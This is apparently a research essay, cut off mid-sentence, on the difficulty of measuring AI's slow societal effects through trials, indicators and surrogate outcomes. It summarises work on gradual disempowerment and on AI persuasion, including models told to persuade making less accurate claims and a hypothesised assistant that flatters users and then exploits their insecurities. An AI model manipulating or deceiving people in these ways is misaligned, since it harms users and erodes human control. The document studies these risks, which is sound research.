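One reply is that people once disagreed just as much about poverty and inflation, and governments now publish figures for both. To measure inflation, a statistical office chooses a basket of goods and checks the prices every month. Economists still argue over how to treat a phone that costs the same as last year's but does more. Unions and central banks use the figure anyway, because the same office applies the same published rules each time. Poverty lines are more obviously a convention, since a one-dollar rise in income that moves someone above the line barely changes their life.

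An indicator can also be useful when neither a rise nor a fall is always good. Many central banks, for example, aim for inflation of about 2 percent a year and treat both much higher and much lower inflation as a problem. Researchers could similarly agree to judge trust in news by how closely it matches the accuracy of the news, rather than by whether it rises.

*Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2025) makes a philosophical case that measures of democracy can improve as measures of temperature did. Scientists began with the sensation of heat, which varies from person to person, built instruments from that poor starting point, and used the results to correct it. In Crasnow's view, measures of democracy can improve by fitting together with theory, observation and the purposes of research. For example, many political scientists accept that democracies don't go to war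 with each other. If a new index classified two warring countries as democracies, its makers would have to explain the exception.

Crasnow also recognizes that the comparison is limited, because physical laws connect temperature to pressure and volume, and political science has no such laws. Measures of democracy also involve values. At a conference panel on Little and Meng's work, one participant pointed out that autocratic rulers had cited it as evidence that talk of backsliding was exaggerated.

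The reply works best for economic structure, because statistical offices already collect much of the data and prices and wages are fairly easy to observe. It works less well for democracy, because a government can dispute whether its courts are independent far more easily than the price of bread. For epistemic health, people with opposing politics would first have to accept one body's judgment of which news is accurate.

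A convention also has to remain usable when the thing it measures changes. If a statistical office had fixed a definition of "news" in 2015, it would probably have listed newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Under that definition, a person who now gets news from a chatbot would count as someone who doesn't follow the news. If the office added chatbots to the list, it could no longer tell how much of any change in trust came from the new definition.

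## Finding a comparison and isolating AI's part

Suppose a country did settle on one measure of trust in news, and the figure fell by seven points in five years. To find out how much of the fall AI caused, researchers would need to estimate how trust would have changed without AI. Active Site had a comparison for its study because it kept its control group away from chatbots, but researchers can't keep a whole country away from AI.

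More than a billion people now use AI, and the people who don't are a poor guide to what the world would be like without it. They often differ from users in age, income or occupation, and those differences may explain any gap between the two groups. Other people's use of AI also affects them. A farmer who has never opened a chatbot may read a newspaper that AI helped write, and he lives under the same government as everyone else. If AI pushes down the price of translation, a translator who refuses to use it will earn less too. A study comparing translators who use AI with those who don't could miss that loss completely.

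### A gain for each user and none for the group

When one person's use of AI affects people who don't use it, economists call the effect a spillover. General-equilibrium effects are changes that appear only when most people adopt something, because wages, prices and other people's behavior then adjust.

A randomized trial of an AI tool can mislead when the tool affects people who don't have it, or when its effect changes as more people use it. Imagine 100 equally good applicants for 20 jobs. Without AI, each has a 20 percent chance of being hired. Researchers then give a random 50 of them an AI tool that improves their applications. The 50 with the tool get 12 of the jobs (24 percent) and the other 50 get 8 (16 percent). The trial correctly shows that applicants with the tool have an 8-percentage-point advantage over the control group, but half of that gap is the control group's loss. If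 all 100 applicants get the tool, there are still only 20 jobs, so each applicant's chance returns to 20 percent.

Real trials can also fail to show whether one group's gain is another's loss. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) randomized 480,948 new members of an online job platform. Half got software that suggested corrections to their résumés, and they were 8 percent more likely to be hired. The researchers say they can't tell how many of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else. They expected the number to be small, and thought it might even be good if newcomers gained at the expense of established workers. That may be fair, but it would still move jobs from one group to another.

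Researchers can measure such transfers if they plan for them. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French program that helped young, educated people find work. They randomly decided what share of jobseekers in each of 235 local labor markets would get help (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose who would get it within each market. They could then compare people who got no help in markets where most others did with people in markets where nobody did. After eight months, people assigned to the program were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of jobseekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce. The program's net benefit seems to have been very small.

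Spillovers can also make an effect look too small. In 2010, researchers randomized Facebook messages encouraging people to vote in the US congressional elections. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the messages went to 61 million users and got about 60,000 more of them to vote. They also got about 280,000 people to vote through close friends who had received a message. A simple comparison of people who did and didn't get the message would have missed most of the effect.

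### How many people a trial needs

Slow effects would be hard to detect even without spillovers, because they may be small for any one person. A textbook rule gives the approximate number of people a trial needs in each group:

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. A trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed at a laboratory task without AI and 25 percent with it. Then p is 0.15 and d is 0.20, so the trial needs 16 × 0.1275 / 0.04, or about 50 people per group.

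Now suppose AI moves half a percentage point of voters from one candidate to another in an evenly divided country. The average is about 0.5 and the difference is 0.005, so the trial needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.000025, or 160,000 people per group. Because the rule squares the difference, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 5 to 25 percent | About 50 |
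| 5 points, starting near 50 percent | About 1,600 |
| 1.6 points, starting near 50 percent | About 15,600 |
| Half a point, starting near 50 percent | About 160,000 |

A shift of half a percentage point can decide an election. In a country with 10 million voters, that is 50,000 people. Each one who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. That is enough to turn a loss of 50.4 to 49.6 percent into a win. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each.

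A laboratory trial doesn't need this kind of precision, because developers mostly worry about large gains in a rare ability. In elections, people have reason to worry about a change too small for almost any trial to detect.

### The 2020 election experiments

Social media is the closest precedent, because researchers have run very large trials of its political effects. The best known are from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

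Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The control group got $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the groups differed for the remaining five. Leaving either platform had effects close to zero on polarization, turnout, and whether people thought the election was legitimate. It reduced political participation, mostly online activities such as posting and signing petitions. People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news, though they may have believed fewer false stories.

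Other teams in the project kept people on the platforms but changed what they saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes among 23,377 users. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks. They found no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization or turnout among 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram.

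*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of replacing the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The change greatly reduced the time people spent on the platforms and increased the amount of untrustworthy content they saw, but it had little effect on their political attitudes over three months.

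These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few weeks of Facebook make an ordinary user much more partisan, but weaker evidence against small effects. Nyhan and colleagues had calculated that 24,480 people would be enough to detect a shift of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice. The textbook rule gives about 31,000, but researchers can often use fewer people by adjusting for what they already know about each participant. A shift of 1.6 points is more than three times the half point that could decide a close election.

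In the deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook appeared to lower Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by 1.16 percentage points. The result looked statistically significant by itself but narrowly missed the team's preregistered threshold, which adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. So one of the largest experiments on social media and politics couldn't settle whether Facebook had shifted the vote by a politically important amount.

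Its estimate for hostility between supporters of the two parties is also ambiguous. Leaving Facebook reduced this hostility by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But Allcott and colleagues cite research showing that such hostility has grown by an average of only 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the estimated reduction is as large as about a year and a half of that growth. The estimate may well be noise, but a slow effect would look much the same in a short trial.

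### A control group that changed during the study

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later questioned the control group in the experiment with the newest-first feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group was using that feed, and the original paper had not reported the changes.

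Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ordinary feed than in the newest-first feed. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Temporary measures might therefore explain a considerable part of the ordinary feed's advantage. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly.

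Courthouse News reported that the original team replied in a letter published alongside the criticism. The team had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a reasonable defense of the experiment itself, because random assignment still gave a fair comparison between the two feeds people had that autumn. But readers couldn't learn from a general warning about other algorithms that this one changed partway through. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

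The criticism mainly affects the finding about untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues suggest it could extend to other results in the paper, but they don't show that people's attitudes would have changed more under the usual feed. They also worry that a company could improve its algorithm because it knows researchers are studying it. The same could happen with AI, since developers update their models often and publish few details about the changes.

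### What such trials leave out

Every experiment in the project changed the experience of some individuals and left the platforms in place. A person who gave up Facebook in September 2020 still had friends who used it, watched news from journalists who followed it, and chose between candidates who campaigned on it. The trial can estimate how five weeks away affected the people who left, but not what American politics would have been like without Facebook. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that removing many users, or the whole platform, could change how people get information and what the media cover.

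The participants were also unusual. Meta showed invitations for the deactivation experiment to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 20,000 were in the main analysis. The researchers weighted their results to match Facebook's users more closely, but they could not use weighting to learn how the experiment would have affected people who would never deactivate their accounts for $150.

The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* quotes the project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who didn't know why changing the feeds had so little effect on attitudes. The changes may have been too short, the platforms may already have had their effect over many years, or people may get too much of their information elsewhere. If the last explanation is right, social media is less important than its critics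 think, but if the platforms had already done their damage, the same result is compatible with a very large effect.

The null results also do not always replicate. An earlier experiment, conducted before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes the experimental results on false beliefs as mixed, too.

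### Which model, and which other causes

Even a study that isolated AI's effect on a society would not show which developer was responsible. A student might ask ChatGPT for help with an essay, read an AI summary in a search engine, and get feedback from a school tool that runs on a third company's model. If the student's writing gets worse over three years, testing one model cannot show how much of the decline each product caused.

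People also switch products. In the deactivation experiment, those who left Facebook spent more time on other social media and news apps, and the increase equaled about a quarter of the time the control group spent on Facebook. For Instagram, the figure was more than half. So the experiment partly compared each platform with its competitors, rather than with no social media.

The same problem would be worse for chatbots that give similar answers. If five companies offered almost identical chatbots that together had made a country's voters less well informed, withdrawing one would not make voters better informed, because its users would move to the other four. Each company could then run an honest study that correctly showed its own chatbot made no difference, even though the five together had caused the harm. A safety framework based on what one company's model adds would miss this harm.

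AI's effects are also hard to separate from those of other causes, as in the decline of public debate. If AI speeds up the closure of a newspaper that was already losing money, there may be no single correct way to decide how much of the closure to attribute to AI. Economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs for similar reasons.

### How little of the education research can test cause

AI's effects should be easier to isolate in education than in many other areas, because schools test students regularly, classes are fairly separate, and a teacher can let one class use a chatbot and not another. Even so, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review from November, found strong causal evidence in only 52 (about 3 percent) of the 1,686 papers in its collection.

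The percentage needs some care because the collection includes descriptive studies and reviews that weren't meant to test cause and effect. In updating their review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues examined 868 papers, of which only 201 were randomized trials or tried to build a comparison in some other way. A language model made a first selection, which may have missed some good papers. Researchers then read 97 and found 32 convincing enough to meet the standard.

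In the better studies, students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. Some gains lasted three days to a week after the lesson. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether AI produces long-term gains in learning.

Combining many weak studies doesn't solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pool earlier research on AI in education. All of them reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws in this research that peer reviewers had missed.

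### Comparisons that arise by accident

Researchers can sometimes find a comparison without running a trial. A natural experiment uses an event outside their control that affects some people or activities but not others. Similarly, in a staggered rollout, a company gives a new tool to some customers before others, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

Walker and colleagues describe a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of an online mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Students could easily paste the platform's text practice problems into a chatbot, but problems that relied on graphs were harder to enter. After the release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests, where cheating was difficult.

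This design compares problems instead of people, so it works even if every student has ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT made students lazier about all mathematics, they would do worse on both kinds of problem, and the comparison would not detect the decline common to both. The design also stops working once students can give a chatbot a picture of a graph.

On April 19, 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a cover letter with one click, but only for workers on its more expensive membership plans. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied this partial rollout using a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the outcomes of workers with access changed after the launch, and subtracted the change among workers without access. The subtraction removes the effect of anything else that affected both groups equally, such as a slow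 month for hiring.

The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is a strong assumption here, because workers with access were far more active and had better reputations. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month earlier, and anyone could pay to write cover letters with it. Cui and colleagues had to assume that GPT-4's effect on the difference between the groups had stabilized within that month.

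Cui and colleagues found strong evidence that access to the AI tool made cover letters match the job descriptions more closely. They also estimated that access raised the chance of an employer contacting the applicant by 5.2 percent, from about 7.4 to 7.8 in every 100 applications. They call this second result only suggestive because it doesn't hold up if the contact rates of applicants with and without access would have diverged slightly anyway.

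Meanwhile, the whole market changed. Before the launch, a letter that closely matched the job was a sign of a serious applicant. Afterward, the link between a close match and being contacted weakened by 52 percent overall, and by about 36 percent among letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so people who still wrote their own careful letters got less credit for them. A simple trial would use these people as its control group, even though the tool had affected them too. Cui and colleagues argue that this spillover probably affected both groups about equally. If so, their estimate measures the benefit of access in the changed market, but not the tool's effect on the market.

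The researchers had no second market without the tool, so to study the market itself they had to compare it before and after the launch, which is weaker evidence. The share of jobs that led to an interview or a hire did not noticeably change. As in the example with 20 jobs, some applicants may have gained while the total stayed the same. Employers also gave more weight to workers' reputations when choosing whom to contact, which could make it harder for newcomers to get started.

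A stable total can hide a large change in who gets hired. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same platform to model the market and simulate hiring if written applications gave employers no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. A simulation can show what happens when everyone adopts AI, which a partial rollout can't, but its results depend on the model's assumptions about how workers and employers behave. This one also describes an extreme case, since Cui and colleagues found that employers still gave cover letters some weight when deciding whom to contact.

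These methods can restore a comparison when AI reaches some schools, companies or job platforms before others. They are much less useful for a national election or a shared news system. Crépon and colleagues could measure spillovers because France has many local labor markets, but a country has only one national government at a time. Even if someone could randomly choose which of 100 countries got AI, the trial could, by the textbook rule, reliably detect only a huge effect, such as a rise from 5 to 25 percent in the share of countries whose democracy collapsed.

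## Effects that take longer than a model's lifetime

Suppose one of two similar school districts gives every ten-year-old an AI tutor and the other does not, and researchers follow the children for eight years to see how well they judge what they read as adults. By the time the results come out, no school will be able to buy the tutor that the study began with. In the year before Bengio and colleagues published their February 2026 report, AI agents went from reliably completing coding tasks that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour, and models have improved a great deal since then.

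The researchers could freeze the tutor at its first version, but within a year or two they would be testing something no school would choose. If they instead let the developer update it, the children would use perhaps a dozen models in turn, and the result would be an average over all of them. If one version habitually flattered pupils and caused most of the harm, the average would hide that. A school board might still prefer the second design, since it has to decide about AI tutors in general and would get the updates too. But the developer could fairly answer any bad result by saying that it had fixed the problem years ago.

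### Early effects that fade, grow or reverse

The children, teachers and parents would change too. Bengio and colleagues think it can be hard to tell short-term adjustment to a new tool from lasting change, and that this matters especially in education. A class that writes worse essays in its first term with a chatbot may be losing a skill or still learning to use the chatbot.

Some early harms fade because people learn to protect themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls these defenses cultural "antibodies", citing spam email, which people slowly learned to recognize. Other effects grow over time. For example, if teenagers expect AI to take over translation, fewer will study languages, and clients will then have fewer human translators to hire. This could begin before AI can translate well.

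An effect can also reverse. In a simple economic model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise at first as AI takes over one task after another, then collapse before automation is complete. An economist who studied only the early years would conclude that AI raises wages.

Expectations about AI can also change its effects. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that people respond to what they believe about AI as much as to what it does, and compares this to a bank that fails because its customers expect it to. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If researchers correctly warned that AI tutors would harm reading and parents took the tutors away, the warning would look like a false alarm.

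### Knowing too little, then acting too late

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course fairly easily but doesn't know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

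*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes hard to control because people and institutions organize themselves around it, and those who benefit from it then resist changes. A school district that had let its reading specialists go because it had AI tutors could not simply switch the tutors off. AI is unusual in that a developer can change a model in days, so the model may stay easy to control long after people's dependence on it has become hard to undo.

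Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma of control, though Genus and Stirling complain that many writers who cite the dilemma don't engage much with them. The remedies include making decisions that people can correct later, keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. None of these requires an accurate forecast. AI does badly on the last because a small number of models underpin products in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every product that uses it.

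Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. In the previous year's version, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, the concern was that early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 version adds the risk of entrenchment, which is more serious because a bad rule that stays in force can get in the way of a better one.

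For example, some governments decide which models need extra safeguards by how much computing power went into training them. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers. A threshold based only on the computing power used in training may miss that improvement.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, favors early precautions against severe harms, even on limited evidence. It defers some other risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, and expects that people will still foresee those risks in time. This expectation is reasonable for a danger that depends on a new capability, since testers can watch for it, but less so for a slow effect, which may come from millions of people using capabilities that models already have.

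*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before acting leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to study. For example, it is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a social group, but the model may still associate the group with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. The paper also cites the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985, which called for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison with tobacco is limited because researchers had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence for most slow effects of AI.

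Casper and colleagues also quote an opposing view from a group of 17 researchers, who think the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Casper and colleagues mainly want governments to start with rules that produce evidence. Requiring a company to share data commits a government to much less than banning a product does.

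### How small effects add up

A slow effect can build up without any event that draws attention to it. Suppose a month of using an assistant lowers people's willingness to consider other views by one point on some scale. The total change after five years depends on whether each month's effect lasts, fades or grows.

| Effects from earlier months | Total after 1 month | After 1 year | After 5 years |
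|---|---|---|---|
| Fade by 10 percent a month | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Persist unchanged | 1 | 12 | 60 |
| Grow by 2 percent a month | 1 | 13 | 114 |

A one-month study would measure a one-point effect in all three cases. Even after a year, researchers would struggle to distinguish effects that persist from effects that reinforce each other, although the second kind eventually becomes almost twice as large.

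Effects accumulate less simply than this arithmetic suggests because, as Li and colleagues point out, the order of events matters. A request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and details a user shared for separate tasks can reveal much more when combined. A later conversation can also correct an earlier mistake. Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on such histories.

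Every post in a social media feed can follow the rules while the feed as a whole shows someone only one point of view. One study found that people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Another found that using social media was associated with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others, and little or no difference in the rest. A study that reported only the average could miss the adolescents whose moods were worse.

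Li and colleagues treat this research as a guide to what to measure in AI, not as proof that AI does the same. Their main example is an assistant that flatters a user, learns the user's insecurities as a result, and later exploits them. They acknowledge that no study has shown the whole sequence.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, compares the accumulation of AI harms across a society to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. A modest shock can be the final trigger because institutions are already weak by then. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where false content has made rational public debate almost impossible and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. If a bank failure then brought down the government, investigators might blame the bank, because its failure would be the only cause that happened on a specific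 date.

Kasirzadeh also expects temporary recoveries along the way. A study that ended during one of them would be falsely reassuring, because the recovery would not last.

### Gradual disempowerment

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that researchers had paid particularly little attention to "passive" loss of control, in which AI systems don't actively undermine human control but people lose it anyway. Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed argument that this could happen, in six steps:

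1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need their labor. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for work.
3. If AI does more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.
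4. Society already rewards some harmful behavior, such as making products addictive, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion.
6. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence decisions. In the worst case, they could no longer secure what they need to survive.

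All of this can happen if companies, officials and consumers keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time, even if no AI system seeks power.

This effect would be especially difficult to evaluate because it would also weaken the institutions that should detect it. The economy might grow quickly while crime fell and elections went ahead on schedule, so the usual statistics would look good. Officials who wanted to check how an AI system made its decisions might need another AI system to explain them. If voters realized what they had lost, they would have less power to get it back.

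Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three systems. All of them are hard to interpret.

| System | Some proposed indicators | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of economic output, separate from labor and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A manager who approves every AI recommendation still appears to be deciding |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI; how common and how deep relationships with AI are | People may direct AI closely, or barely at all, when making the same song |
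| State | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Many laws were hard to understand long before AI |

They also want early warnings of harmful feedback between the systems, for instance by tracking AI's role in lobbying. They acknowledge that researchers have no outside reference point for how well a society serves its members, and don't yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Their indicators describe whole societies, whereas other researchers look for signs of disempowerment in individual chat logs.

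Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because fixing one can weaken another. A government that taxed AI companies to support everyone, for example, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They also don't expect owning shares in AI companies to protect people's influence for long. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

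Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their accounts society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Organized resistance to past technologies changed how people used them. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI too, possibly before the most powerful systems arrive, and thinks it could slow, redirect or reverse the trends.

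This is a strong objection to treating either scenario as a forecast, but it is somewhat unfair to both. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, which only leads governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues think resistance could fail because companies and countries that hold back from using AI will lose out to those that don't. The disagreement is over whether opposition would be strong enough while people still had the power to make it effective.

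The third step of the argument may be the most doubtful. Kulveit and colleagues support it by noting that states that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Norway isn't a perfect counterexample, since it still taxes its citizens and needs their work, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive a good deal of new wealth that doesn't come from citizens.

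In their report, Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate until they cause wider social damage, and they say methods for detecting such effects are lacking. Kasirzadeh and two of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* helped write it.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

If researchers can't wait for the late outcome, they might measure something earlier that predicts it, called a surrogate outcome in medicine. For example, a drug trial can measure blood pressure within weeks, and doctors know that drugs that lower it usually prevent strokes years later.

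A surrogate must correlate with the late outcome, and the treatment's effect on that outcome must work through the surrogate or at least closely follow the effect on it. Doctors learned the importance of the second requirement from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by the drugs, then gave some of them one of two such drugs and the others a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate while harming patients in some other way.

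Researchers therefore check a surrogate against past trials that lasted long enough to measure both outcomes. For each trial, they compare the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the late outcome. If the two effects agree across many trials, researchers can end a new trial early with some confidence. Sargent and colleagues did this in 2005 for colon cancer, with 18 trials and 20,898 patients. Treatments that left more people alive and free of cancer after three years also tended to leave more people alive after five.

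The method can work for social outcomes too. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) used a job training program in California to test whether employment in the first year and a half could predict the program's effect over nine years. The prediction was accurate, but they could check it only because they had data for all nine years.

No such record exists for AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so no trial of it could have followed people for much more than four years. Two user studies that Li and colleagues cite lasted three and four weeks. Research on social media doesn't fill the gap, because the 2020 election experiments lasted only weeks or months. Nor can anyone check whether indicators of disempowerment, such as AI's share of the economy, predict a loss of human influence, because no society has yet lost its influence that way.

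Model turnover would also limit the usefulness of any surrogate that researchers managed to check. A measure that worked for chatbots that only answer questions might fail for later systems that act on a user's behalf, because those systems could affect people by a different route, as the heart drugs did. Checking a surrogate also takes many long trials, and if a ten-year trial began today, the first result would come at the end of 2036.

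## Short studies of people and of model behavior

Researchers who can't wait until 2036 can study one short step in a slow process. They borrow the design of the acute-harm trials and apply it to something they can measure within days or weeks. Take the fear that chatbots will decide elections. Several things would have to happen:

1. Voters discuss politics with a chatbot, or it brings politics up.
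2. The conversation changes their minds.
3. The change lasts until election day.
4. They vote differently because of it.
5. Enough of them move in the same direction to change the result, whatever the other side does.

Most experiments have assumed that a conversation takes place and measured whether it changes people's minds. Newer ones also measure how long the change lasts, whether people act on it, and how often such conversations happen.

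### Persuasion in a paid survey

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

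The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved agreement by about 12 points compared with a control group, and xAI's Grok 3 moved it by about 9. People who talked with GPT-4o changed their views about 40 percent more than people who read a 200-word message it had written.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but the way developers trained and instructed a model mattered more. The team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Telling the model about the individual user added less than half a point. Models moved people most, by 10.6 points, when told to provide plenty of facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when simply told to be persuasive.

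The persuasive models were often less accurate. The team compared a sample of a language model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, then used the model to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81 percent as accurate. When GPT-4o's March version was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model trying to make many claims gets more of them wrong. If so, a developer could make a model less truthful just by training it to be convincing.

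A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original persuasive effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation, and 2,782 rated their views a second time. AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The same experiments compared AI with people, which matters because a voter who doesn't hear from a chatbot may hear from a canvasser instead. AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Human persuaders' effects had also faded, from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

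AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The debaters typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. This finding concerns persuasion by text and may not apply to a conversation on a doorstep.

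### From opinions to actions

Changes in people's opinions are also poor predictors of what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants had to give their names and email addresses on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

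The models and strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that collected the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

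One study compared only 15 combinations of model and strategy, and the other only 8 strategies, so they could have missed a modest relationship between effects on opinions and effects on behavior. Still, the results give reason to doubt that opinions can serve as a surrogate outcome for behavior. Signing a petition is also much easier than voting. The participants signed minutes after the conversation, whereas a voter may have to remember the argument for weeks and then go to a polling place.

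### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to have the conversation. Voters in an election aren't paid to spend nine minutes discussing the railways or immigration with a chatbot that disagrees with them, and many people avoid political content when they can. Voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and journalists, and they have often supported the same party for years. A survey participant hears one side of one issue and answers right afterward.

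Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people decide for themselves what to talk about. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight:

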